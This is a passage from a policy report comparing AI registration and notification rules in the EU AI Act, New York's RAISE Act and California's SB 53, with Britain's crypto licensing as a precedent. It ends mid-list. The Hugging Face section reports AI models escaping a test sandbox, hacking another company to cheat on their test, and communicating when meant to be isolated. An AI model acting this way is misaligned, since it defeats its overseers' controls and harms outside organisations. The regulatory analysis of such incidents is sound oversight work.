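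A registry alone would not accomplish any of this. The Commerce Department could run one, read every filing, and still send a private letter under export law. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the statutory procedure the only way to withdraw a model from sale, or apply the same rules on reasons and appeals to export controls. Presidents of either party would probably resist either change, because a flexible power over dangerous technology is useful in an emergency.

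## Notification of the most powerful models in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission, the Union's executive, of their most powerful models. The United States proposed a similar requirement in 2024 and then dropped it. The EU requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

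### What Article 52 requires

The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for instance through cyber-attacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. A model qualifies if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, one-tenth of New York's threshold, has such abilities. The ten thousand chips that need four months to reach 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^25 in about twelve days.

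Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers normally learn this before the model passes the threshold. In its guidance, the Commission tells them to estimate a model's compute before a large training run, since a company has to commit so many chips in advance. The notice should therefore arrive well before the model's release, which is when McKernon and colleagues would have collected it. Still, a developer that fixed the size of a twelve-day run on the day it began could finish training before the notice was due.

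The notice must contain information showing that the model meets the condition, which may be little more than a compute figure. The developer must also keep detailed documents on the model's design, training, data and energy use, but the AI Office sees them only if it asks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This resembles the EU's data protection rules, under which organisations keep records and show them on request.

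Developers can choose to calculate a model's compute from its design or from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. Chips never run at their full theoretical speed, so the second method depends on an estimate of how close they came. If a cluster could in theory have performed 2 × 10^25 operations during a run, the model falls below the threshold at 45 per cent of full speed and above it at 55 per cent. Developers must count the compute they use to generate artificial training data, unless the data are public, but not the compute that trained the model that generated the data. A company could therefore train a small model on the output of its largest one, pass on some of the larger model's ability, and stay below the threshold.

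The duty to notify applies to companies from any country that put a model on the EU market, including those that release it for free. A model that a company uses only internally also counts if a product sold in the EU depends on it, or if it affects the rights of people there. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. But a laboratory that trains a very large model purely for scientific research has no duty to notify.

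### Contesting the label, and models nobody reported

A developer can argue in its notice that a model above the threshold should not be subject to the extra duties, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. It cannot rely on safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission considers what the model could do without them. The duties apply while the Commission reviews the argument, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it notifies the developer.

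More developers will have good objections as the threshold ages. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, and 10^25 FLOP reflects the technology of 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had made no commitment by April. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". Until it changes, the AI Office has to consider each objection separately, whereas a higher threshold would remove many models at once.

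If the Commission learns of a model that a developer should have reported but did not, it may designate that model as having systemic risk. It may also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. Its criteria include how autonomously a model works and which tools it can use. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

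This partly answers Toner and Fist's worry about a small model that turns out to be dangerous, since the Commission would need only a decision, not a new law. But the Commission would still have to learn about the model from someone, and the 60-member expert panel did not meet until mid-2026, almost a year after the notification duty began.

### The number of notices and the missing list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for the first edition. An unsigned web page claims that one came out in May 2026, which is hard to accept without support from the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release of 30 July, describes the AI Office's new complaint tools, its scientific adviser and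 its expert panel but does not mention a list. A list published two months earlier would have been an obvious thing to include, so its absence counts against the claim but does not disprove it.

The number of notices is also unknown. A European Commission page on the start of enforcement reports that the AI Office has received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but gives no figure. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (EU threatens AI providers with model recalls) (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the Union.

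The AI Office almost certainly has its own working list. When it sent formal questions in August, it asked developers of models with systemic risk extra ones, so officials must have decided who belonged in that group.

Outside counts give only a rough idea of how long the list should be. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance blog, reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 12 notable models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2026. This second-hand figure is probably too low, since many developers keep their compute secret and the count leaves out models not considered "notable". In the same month, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

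Even an exact count would not show how many notices the Commission should have. The Commission treats every version a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so several products with different names may need only one notice. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A version released in late 2026 could still fall within that period if it was built on a training run from early 2025. The Commission's guidance accepts this and adds that outsiders may need unpublished details of the training to tell whether a release is a new model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, advises companies to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasons.

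Nobody outside the Commission can calculate the compliance rate for Article 52. Outsiders can estimate it for a related duty because the documents are public. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, whether or not the model has systemic risk. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and another 20 models that, in the lab's judgement, should have had one, excluding those with until 2027 to comply. If the lab is right, about two-thirds (39 of 59) had complied just after enforcement began.

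The lab could find the gaps because the summaries are public, but outsiders cannot spot a missing Article 52 notice in the same way. Compliance with Article 52 may well be better, since it covers fewer and better-known companies. However, Bertuzzi (2026) also reported an AI Office official's complaint that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including the data summaries, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

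### What a notice leads to

Article 52 is a form of registration, since a developer does not need the Commission's permission to train or release a model. The notice matters because of the duties that come with the systemic-risk label. The developer has to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties begin when the model crosses the threshold, even if the developer never files. A developer that doesn't file saves only the small effort of doing so and risks a second violation.

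Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn from the market, or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request for information is itself punishable. The AI Office can therefore check the accuracy of a notice by asking for the calculations behind a compute figure. The officials in Congress who run the lobbying register have no such power.

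The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and use its formal powers if those fail. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers and had found officials very cooperative during the first year. The requests indicated that officials now expected developers to have their documents ready.

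Zhang Ying (2026), in the Chinese *Internet Law Review*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission did not publish the full list. Officials had at least begun to ask about conduct, which is more than the American register of company owners ever led to, but the public cannot see the answers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

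In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the test they were taking, and calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

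Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the incident from a company blog post. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Belfield had warned that governments might learn of a powerful new model this way. The company was well known and the Commission was already in contact with developers, but officials still seem to have learned of the model's behaviour at the same time as the public.

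A notice under Article 52 would not have helped, because it describes how much compute went into a model, not what the model did later. The relevant duty is to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It is unclear whether OpenAI had to file such a report.

One difficulty is that the definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover a computer break-in unless it caused serious damage or, for example, exposed personal data in breach of privacy law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

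The other difficulty is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Zhang argues that legislators had a finished product in mind and so failed to cover powerful models that are unreleased. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October, when the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

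The Commission could reply that all versions from one training run are the same model, so a version under test is not "before the market" when an earlier version is already on sale. That could bring Sol within the law, depending on what OpenAI was selling in Europe at the time. But the Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Article 52, under which a developer must give notice as soon as it knows that a model will pass the threshold, often long before release. Legislators apparently wanted to know about such models early, but did not clearly extend the other duties to the same period.

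The incident also shows how much reporting depends on the developer. Zhang writes that OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, more than a month after the news broke. According to Zhang, outside safety experts found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communications by the model during testing in May but let training continue. If that is right, only OpenAI could have reported this in May, when a report would have been far more useful to officials than one in July.

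The Commission's response has so far consisted mainly of questions and warnings. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the Union, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

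The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also summarises an open letter from three advocacy groups, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others. The groups want the Commission to follow its questions with tests of the models and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the Union to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. This is the accuracy problem again, although the AI Office already has the legal power to check filings and mainly lacks the people and methods to do so.

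### The staff of the AI Office

Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in a reply that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit and Stan's figure may describe the same unit at different times or count different posts.

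Either figure is large compared with New York's office but small for the task. The unit has more than 30 developers to question and little more than one person for each, and the same people also have to study incidents, consider objections to the label and test models. In October, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that there was criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites outside experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk, so officials are still working out how to use their power to test models.

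### The database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also creates a separate database of "high-risk" AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a program that marks exams, and it may contain someone else's model. The law lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, and identifies particular uses in each as high-risk. The provider must meet requirements such as keeping logs, managing risks and allowing human oversight, then enter the system in the database before selling it. The database has no compute threshold, so it can include products that would never require notification under Article 52.

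No provider has to register under these rules yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and postpones them. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the sensitive areas. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the high-risk rules move from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission justified the delay by noting that the technical standards companies need were late.

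The delay also enlarges a gap in coverage. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until someone significantly modifies them, although those that public authorities use must comply in 2030. A company can therefore avoid registering for years by launching before the deadline and making only small changes. At first, the register will contain mostly new products and omit some systems that already affect people's schooling or jobs.

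The Commission also wanted fewer detailed entries. A provider whose system works in a sensitive area can decide that it is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or procedural task. Software that sorts job applications into folders by date might qualify, while software that ranks the applicants would not. The original Act still required providers to register systems they had judged not high-risk in this way. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission's 2025 proposal for the Omnibus included "reducing the registration burden" for these providers.

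Those entries are useful because a company that wrongly classes its product as not high-risk escapes the rules, and its entry may be the only sign that an official should check. Outsiders could question US agencies' similar decisions about "high-impact" uses only because the inventory recorded them. The Omnibus proposal is not a safe guide to the final registration rule, because legislators changed it in other ways before adopting it, for example by fixing the new dates and adding bans on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent.

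National authorities, not the AI Office, will do most of the checking. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market supervision, though the deadline was August 2025. The delay gives the other 19 until December 2027 to prepare.

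## The New York and California laws on frontier developers

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to keep a disclosure statement on file and pay a share of the cost of supervision. This is the clearest registration duty that any American law places on frontier developers. California's law, in effect since January 2026, imposes almost the same safety duties but has no register. The European Union requires developers to notify it of their models rather than register themselves.

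### What a developer has to file

Public.Law's online copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists the contents of the statement. A developer gives every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, its main owners, and three people for officials to contact. A private company has to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the cut-off is 50 per cent. An investor with 20 per cent of a private developer would therefore appear in its statement, but not in the next one if the company went public in between.

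The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owner. The ownership trigger is odd because the statement doesn't identify any models. The statement also doesn't cover training runs, computing power or test results, so a company that registers in January 2027 could begin several larger training runs before its renewal in January 2029 without having to update its entry.

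The state office that runs the register could require developers to disclose more. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can also make rules that require further reports. Officials could therefore add models and their compute to the filing without new legislation, although Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the office must seek public comment on new rules. The office has no express power to excuse developers from filing, unlike the US Treasury, which used such a power to exempt domestic companies from reporting their owners.

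### Who has to register

Training after the initial run counts towards the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting one long run into a main run and a series of updates. The Act covers a company as soon as it starts a run it intends to take past the threshold, and the ban on developing without a filing applies from then. McKernon and colleagues would have had the requirement start at the model's release.

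Only large developers have to register, meaning those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 defined them by compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, adopted California's revenue test. They also cut the largest penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

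Revenue is easier for officials to check than compute, but it is a poor guide to what a company can build. A laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors and sold almost nothing could train a model far above the compute threshold without registering. It would still have to publish a basic report on the model and report serious incidents. But the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, so the Act does not penalize a smaller one that fails to publish or report.

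### How officials would learn about models

Information about models comes through a large developer's other duties, which the New York State Senate's text of the Act sets out:

- It must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.
- When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments.
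- Every three months it must send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

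Officials can learn about released models from developers' websites and about some unreleased ones from the quarterly summaries. But developers don't have to state in any of these documents how much compute a model took. Each company determines for itself whether it has passed the threshold, and officials who doubted its answer would have no figure to check. They also could not apply Belfield's test of whether a model's compute, training time and abilities are in proportion.

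The people named in the statement are responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office, but the Act does not expressly require the developer to answer them. The Act also gives the office no express power to inspect a developer or test a model, powers that the EU's AI Office has. The office can pass reports to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer over a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

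### The penalty for not registering

The office can impose the $1,000 daily fine only after a hearing. It can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for not correcting false information in its statement. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for coverage, a full year of fines would total $365,000, or 0.073 per cent of revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same total would be under 0.002 per cent. New Jersey plans to fine unregistered data brokers $2,500 a day.

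Lawyers disagree about whether a developer that fails to register could face penalties larger than the daily fine. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts a missing disclosure statement among these failures. Davis Polk treats the daily fine as the sanction for not registering and the attorney general's penalties as applying to breaches of other duties.

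The wording partly supports each reading. A developer "files" its disclosure statement but "transmits" its quarterly summaries, which favours Davis Polk. However, the daily fine applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act, which suggests that legislators expected other penalties to be available. If Wiley is right, penalties for a first year off the register could reach $1,365,000, or 0.27 per cent of revenue for the smallest firm covered.

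A court order could hurt a developer much more than a fine. Section 1428 forbids unregistered developers from operating their models in the state. The Act has no procedure for shutting a model down, but it leaves existing remedies in place, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law. A judge would probably order the company to register before ordering it to take a popular model offline. But a developer that refused for months to disclose a few names and addresses would risk losing its New York business.

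The clause on the daily fine also contains a drafting slip. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define. A defendant could try to use this, but a court would probably take the term to mean a frontier model that belongs to a large developer.

These doubts may not matter much for compliance, because registering is a small burden. The filing discloses almost nothing sensitive except the owners of private companies, and the state can collect the unpaid levy from a developer that doesn't register.

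### The levy and the office

The levy pays for running the whole Act, including the register. Large developers owe "pro rata shares" of the cost, but the Act does not define whether the shares are equal or depend on size. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $500,000. An eleventh would cut that to about $455,000, so registered companies have a small financial reason to report an unregistered rival. The levy should also pay for people to read the filings, which other registers have lacked.

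The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law firm Jones Walker says the department has a reputation for aggressively enforcing cybersecurity rules. DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, was previously head of compliance at an AI security company, Spangler reports. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes, giving developers just over seven weeks to file before the deadline.

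The attorney general's enforcement unit was still hiring when she announced it a week later. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will also help enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal people, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on intimate images made with AI. The unit will have to divide its time between the RAISE Act and these other laws, which probably produce far more complaints.

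New York is also setting up a centre at Binghamton University to test powerful AI systems, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts its funding at $55 million. The centre could give officials some of their own evidence about models, which Hadfield wanted from a registry. But the Act does not require developers to give the centre access, so its researchers could test only what any customer can use unless developers agree to more.

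The Act is not yet in force, so no developer has missed the deadline and the state has had no violations to punish. DIGIT will have to publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list must leave out their contact people but may apparently include their owners. Outsiders will be able to compare it with the companies known to train very large models, whereas Hadfield's confidential registry would let them check only one model at a time. A missing name will not prove a violation, since private companies need not publish their revenue and many developers keep their compute secret.

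### California's law without a register

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law. Morrison Foerster found that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The table shows the main differences.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2027 | January 2026 |
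| Register of large developers | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives incident reports | Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty the attorney general can seek | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation |

California probably loses little by not having a register. Every large developer must publish a framework on its website, so those that obey the law have already identified themselves, and officials could compile a list from the frameworks in a day or two. New York's register also gives officials the names of the owners, a contact person and, through the levy, money for staff.

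Whistleblower protection may do more for accuracy than any of these, because employees are often the only people who know that a risk assessment is misleading. Spangler reports that New York's attorney general publicised a portal for technology industry whistleblowers in September, but the RAISE Act itself does not protect them.

### What outsiders can check

The frameworks are the most useful public documents under both laws because a large developer can be penalized for violating its own framework. Anthropic published one for California shortly before that state's law took effect.

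In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

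An outside group could raise this complaint by comparing a published promise with a release, much as researchers compare a trial's registered outcome with the published paper. But the company had written the promise and could argue about what it meant. A developer that expects such complaints has a reason to make its next framework vaguer, and neither law sets a minimum level of safety that a framework must reach.

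A developer can also change its framework, but the laws require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, the laws would let a company relax a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The clinical trial registers work better in this respect because sponsors are supposed to commit themselves in advance.

Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. But an outsider cannot tell whether a redacted passage needed protection.

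### Would the laws have caught the Hugging Face break-in?

California's law had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased internal research model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but found a way to communicate.

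It is doubtful whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident", which both laws define in almost the same way. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the break-in fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

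OpenAI could argue that its agents had exploited a flaw without deceiving anyone. Whether that was true would depend on what the models did to hide their behaviour. The definition's exclusion for evaluations designed to provoke deception probably would not apply, because this evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability. A report would have been useful to officials whether or not the incident met the definition, which suggests that the definition is too narrow for incidents that do little damage but reveal a serious weakness.

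The quarterly summaries of internal risks might have given officials earlier warning, but only if the company had assessed this kind of risk. The summaries cover "any assessment" the developer has made, so a company that investigates less has less to report, as under Hadfield's proposal.

New York exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from its freedom of information law, so the public would see little of them. From 2028 DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but because there are so few developers, it may have to remove most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

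Other governments could see more, because the Act lets DIGIT share the reports with them. Narayan proposes doing this through a secure platform that state financial regulators already use. This would help states that have no expert office of their own, but sharing the reports more widely would also increase the risk of leaks.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can pass a law that overrides, or preempts, state laws on the same subject, but an executive order cannot do so by itself. In December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a single, light national policy on AI and set up a task force to sue states whose laws conflicted with it. StateScoop overstates the order's effect when it describes it as a ban on enforcing state AI laws. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that any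 challenge to the state laws would need further action by agencies or the courts, and advises companies to assume that the laws in both states apply.

The White House told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. Hochul called the federal approach an "abdication of responsibility". The patchwork argument weakened when New York copied most of California's text, since a company can now write one framework for both states. It still partly applies to incident reports, which have different deadlines and go to different offices. Chip Dispatch reports that an Illinois law will also take effect in 2027. Filing a company's name and address in a second or third state costs almost nothing, so the register is among the least burdensome parts of these laws.

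DIGIT can let a developer meet New York's 72-hour incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, but Davis Polk notes that no such standard exists yet. This option does not cover registration, so a developer would still have to file in New York even if the federal government set up its own register, unless Congress overrode the state law.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought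 the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it, and in mid-November it was still a discussion draft.

The House wording might leave part of New York's register in place. Section 1428 bars unregistered companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, and only the first of these bans clearly targets development. The state could argue that companies that sell or run models in New York must still file. If a court struck down one part of the Act, a separate clause would keep the rest in force.

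Negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to go further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care, letting the federal government block unsafe models, and overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed a similar bill, developers might no longer have to register under state law, but a federal authority could block their releases.

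## What moving from registration to licensing takes

A federal authority with the power to block AI releases would need, besides a register, a standard to judge models by, people able to apply it and a procedure for refusing releases. The British government has built much of this for crypto firms, which trade or store digital tokens such as bitcoin. These firms have had to register since January 2020, and those in the main lines of business will need a full licence from October 2027.

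### The British register of crypto firms

The register is meant to stop money laundering. The National Audit Office's *Financial services regulation* (2023) explains that a firm must register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, if it exchanges cryptoassets for ordinary money or looks after them for customers. A new firm must register before it opens. The FCA can refuse, so the scheme was licensing from the start by the definition used here, though only to prevent financial crime.

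The FCA's *Feedback on good and poor quality applications* describes how the FCA assesses applicants. Each firm needs an officer who handles reports of suspected money laundering, and the FCA judges whether that person is honest and competent, normally in a face-to-face interview. The firm also submits a business plan with realistic forecasts, an assessment of how criminals might use its services, and evidence that it can monitor transactions and train its staff. The FCA will not approve a firm that relies on its parent company's policies without showing how they apply to its own business.

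By 1 February 2025 the FCA had decided 351 applications and registered 50 of the firms, or 14 per cent. It had formally refused 13 applications and rejected 44 that lacked key documents or were too poor to assess. Applicants withdrew the other 244.

A low approval rate can result from a strict regulator or weak applicants. City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* reports that in the year to April 2026 the FCA approved 13 firms and rejected one. Brett Hillis, the lawyer who obtained the figures, thinks that firms have learned what the FCA will not tolerate and that weaker ones have stopped applying. Applications fell from 27 to 22, which fits his explanation, but approvals could also have risen because the FCA became more lenient.

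### The backlog

The FCA could not keep up with the first wave of applications. It had received 209 by the end of March 2021, 95 of them in June 2020. The FCA said in reply to a freedom of information request that it had registered four of these firms, 39 had withdrawn, and 166 were still waiting. According to Central Banking's *FCA fails to register crypto asset firms by cut-off*, it blamed the complexity and standard of the applications and said the pandemic had prevented some visits to firms. The National Audit Office adds that the FCA was short of staff who understood crypto.

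The FCA gave temporary registration to existing businesses that had applied before 16 December 2020, so that they would not have to close while it assessed their applications. The FCA's *Temporary Registration Regime extended for cryptoasset businesses* says the arrangement was extended from July 2021 to March 2022. The FCA's *Information on registration applications under 5MLD for the use of cryptoassets* (2022) reports that 106 firms held this status. Established firms could therefore trade for more than a year without passing the test that newcomers had to pass before opening.

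Regulators find it hard to close a business on a fixed date after letting it run for two years. Twelve firms, including the digital bank Revolut, were still on the FCA's temporary list of crypto firms three days before it closed, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Faces Crypto Exodus as Firms Sound Off Before FCA Deadline* (2022). City AM's *FCA faces backlash from crypto industry amid regulatory uncertainty* reported that week that the FCA then let firms continue past the deadline while they appealed or sought approval abroad.

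### Firms that moved abroad

Wirex, which provides crypto wallets, planned to serve its 250,000 British customers from Croatia, according to City AM's *Top crypto firms face ejection from UK as FCA deadline looms*. Copper, which stores cryptoassets for clients, withdrew its application in October 2022 and moved its trading team to Switzerland.

Burnie, Dodds and colleagues (2025), in *Fintech 2025*, say that firms generally did not try to register and instead sold into Britain from abroad, outside the reach of the rules. They are lawyers who work in this market, and they give no count of the firms that did this. The FCA received 367 applications, so many firms did try. But the incentive the lawyers describe is plausible, because selling over the internet from abroad was quicker and cheaper than registering, and a firm whose application failed had wasted its money.

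The register did little to protect customers whose firm moved abroad, because they were then dealing with a company the FCA had not approved. The government closed part of this gap in October 2023, when rules on advertising crypto to British consumers took effect for firms at home and abroad. The FCA was also slow to act against unregistered businesses inside Britain. It began supervising crypto firms in January 2020 but took no enforcement action against illegal operators of crypto cash machines until February 2023.

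### The full licence

Even registered firms answered to the FCA for little beyond financial crime. The FCA warned customers in 2021 that it was not responsible for making sure crypto firms protected their clients' money. Under the new regime, firms will need authorisation to run a trading platform, hold cryptoassets for others, deal in them, or issue stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value).

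Cryptoasset firms registered with the FCA must apply again for a licence, and registration does not guarantee one, according to the FCA's *Cryptoasset firms*. The FCA will not accept an old registration form as a licence application, but it will accept the information in a licence application as evidence for registration, because the licence form requires more information.

Applications opened on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *UK Crypto Regulation Gets Underway* (2026) warns that firms applying after 28 February 2027 may have to stop regulated business when the regime begins on 25 October 2027. The new rules can also apply to firms based abroad, for example if they have British staff who arrange deals or if they carry out transactions in Britain.

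The FCA has some experience of spreading out such a workload. After Britain left the European Union, 1,475 European firms entered a temporary scheme that let them keep trading, and the FCA gave them "landing slots", set periods in which to apply for permanent permission. It received 511 applications and had decided 384 by mid-July 2023, which was behind schedule.

The European Union has made a similar change for crypto. Member states had to start registering crypto exchanges and wallet providers in January 2020. Under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, a single licence began to replace the national registers on 30 December 2024. That was about five years after registration began, compared with almost eight in Britain. Firms already operating legally had until 1 July 2026 to obtain the licence, though each country could set an earlier deadline. A firm licensed in one member state can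 serve customers in all of them, so it has less reason to leave the Union but more reason to seek the most lenient regulator inside it.

### Three plans for frontier AI

Several writers have proposed a similar progression for AI developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 contributors include Hadfield and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, treats registration as one of three building blocks, along with safety standards and a way of making developers comply. It leaves open whether an authority should issue licences or punish violations afterwards. Under the licensing option, as Guha and colleagues summarise it, a developer whose model might be very dangerous would have to show that it met the standards to get a licence for wide release. A second licence, for training the model, could depend on protection against theft and a risk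 assessment before the run. This licence would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

The most detailed plan is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. It would work like this:

1. A company that plans a training run above a large compute threshold applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects at each stage and its security measures.
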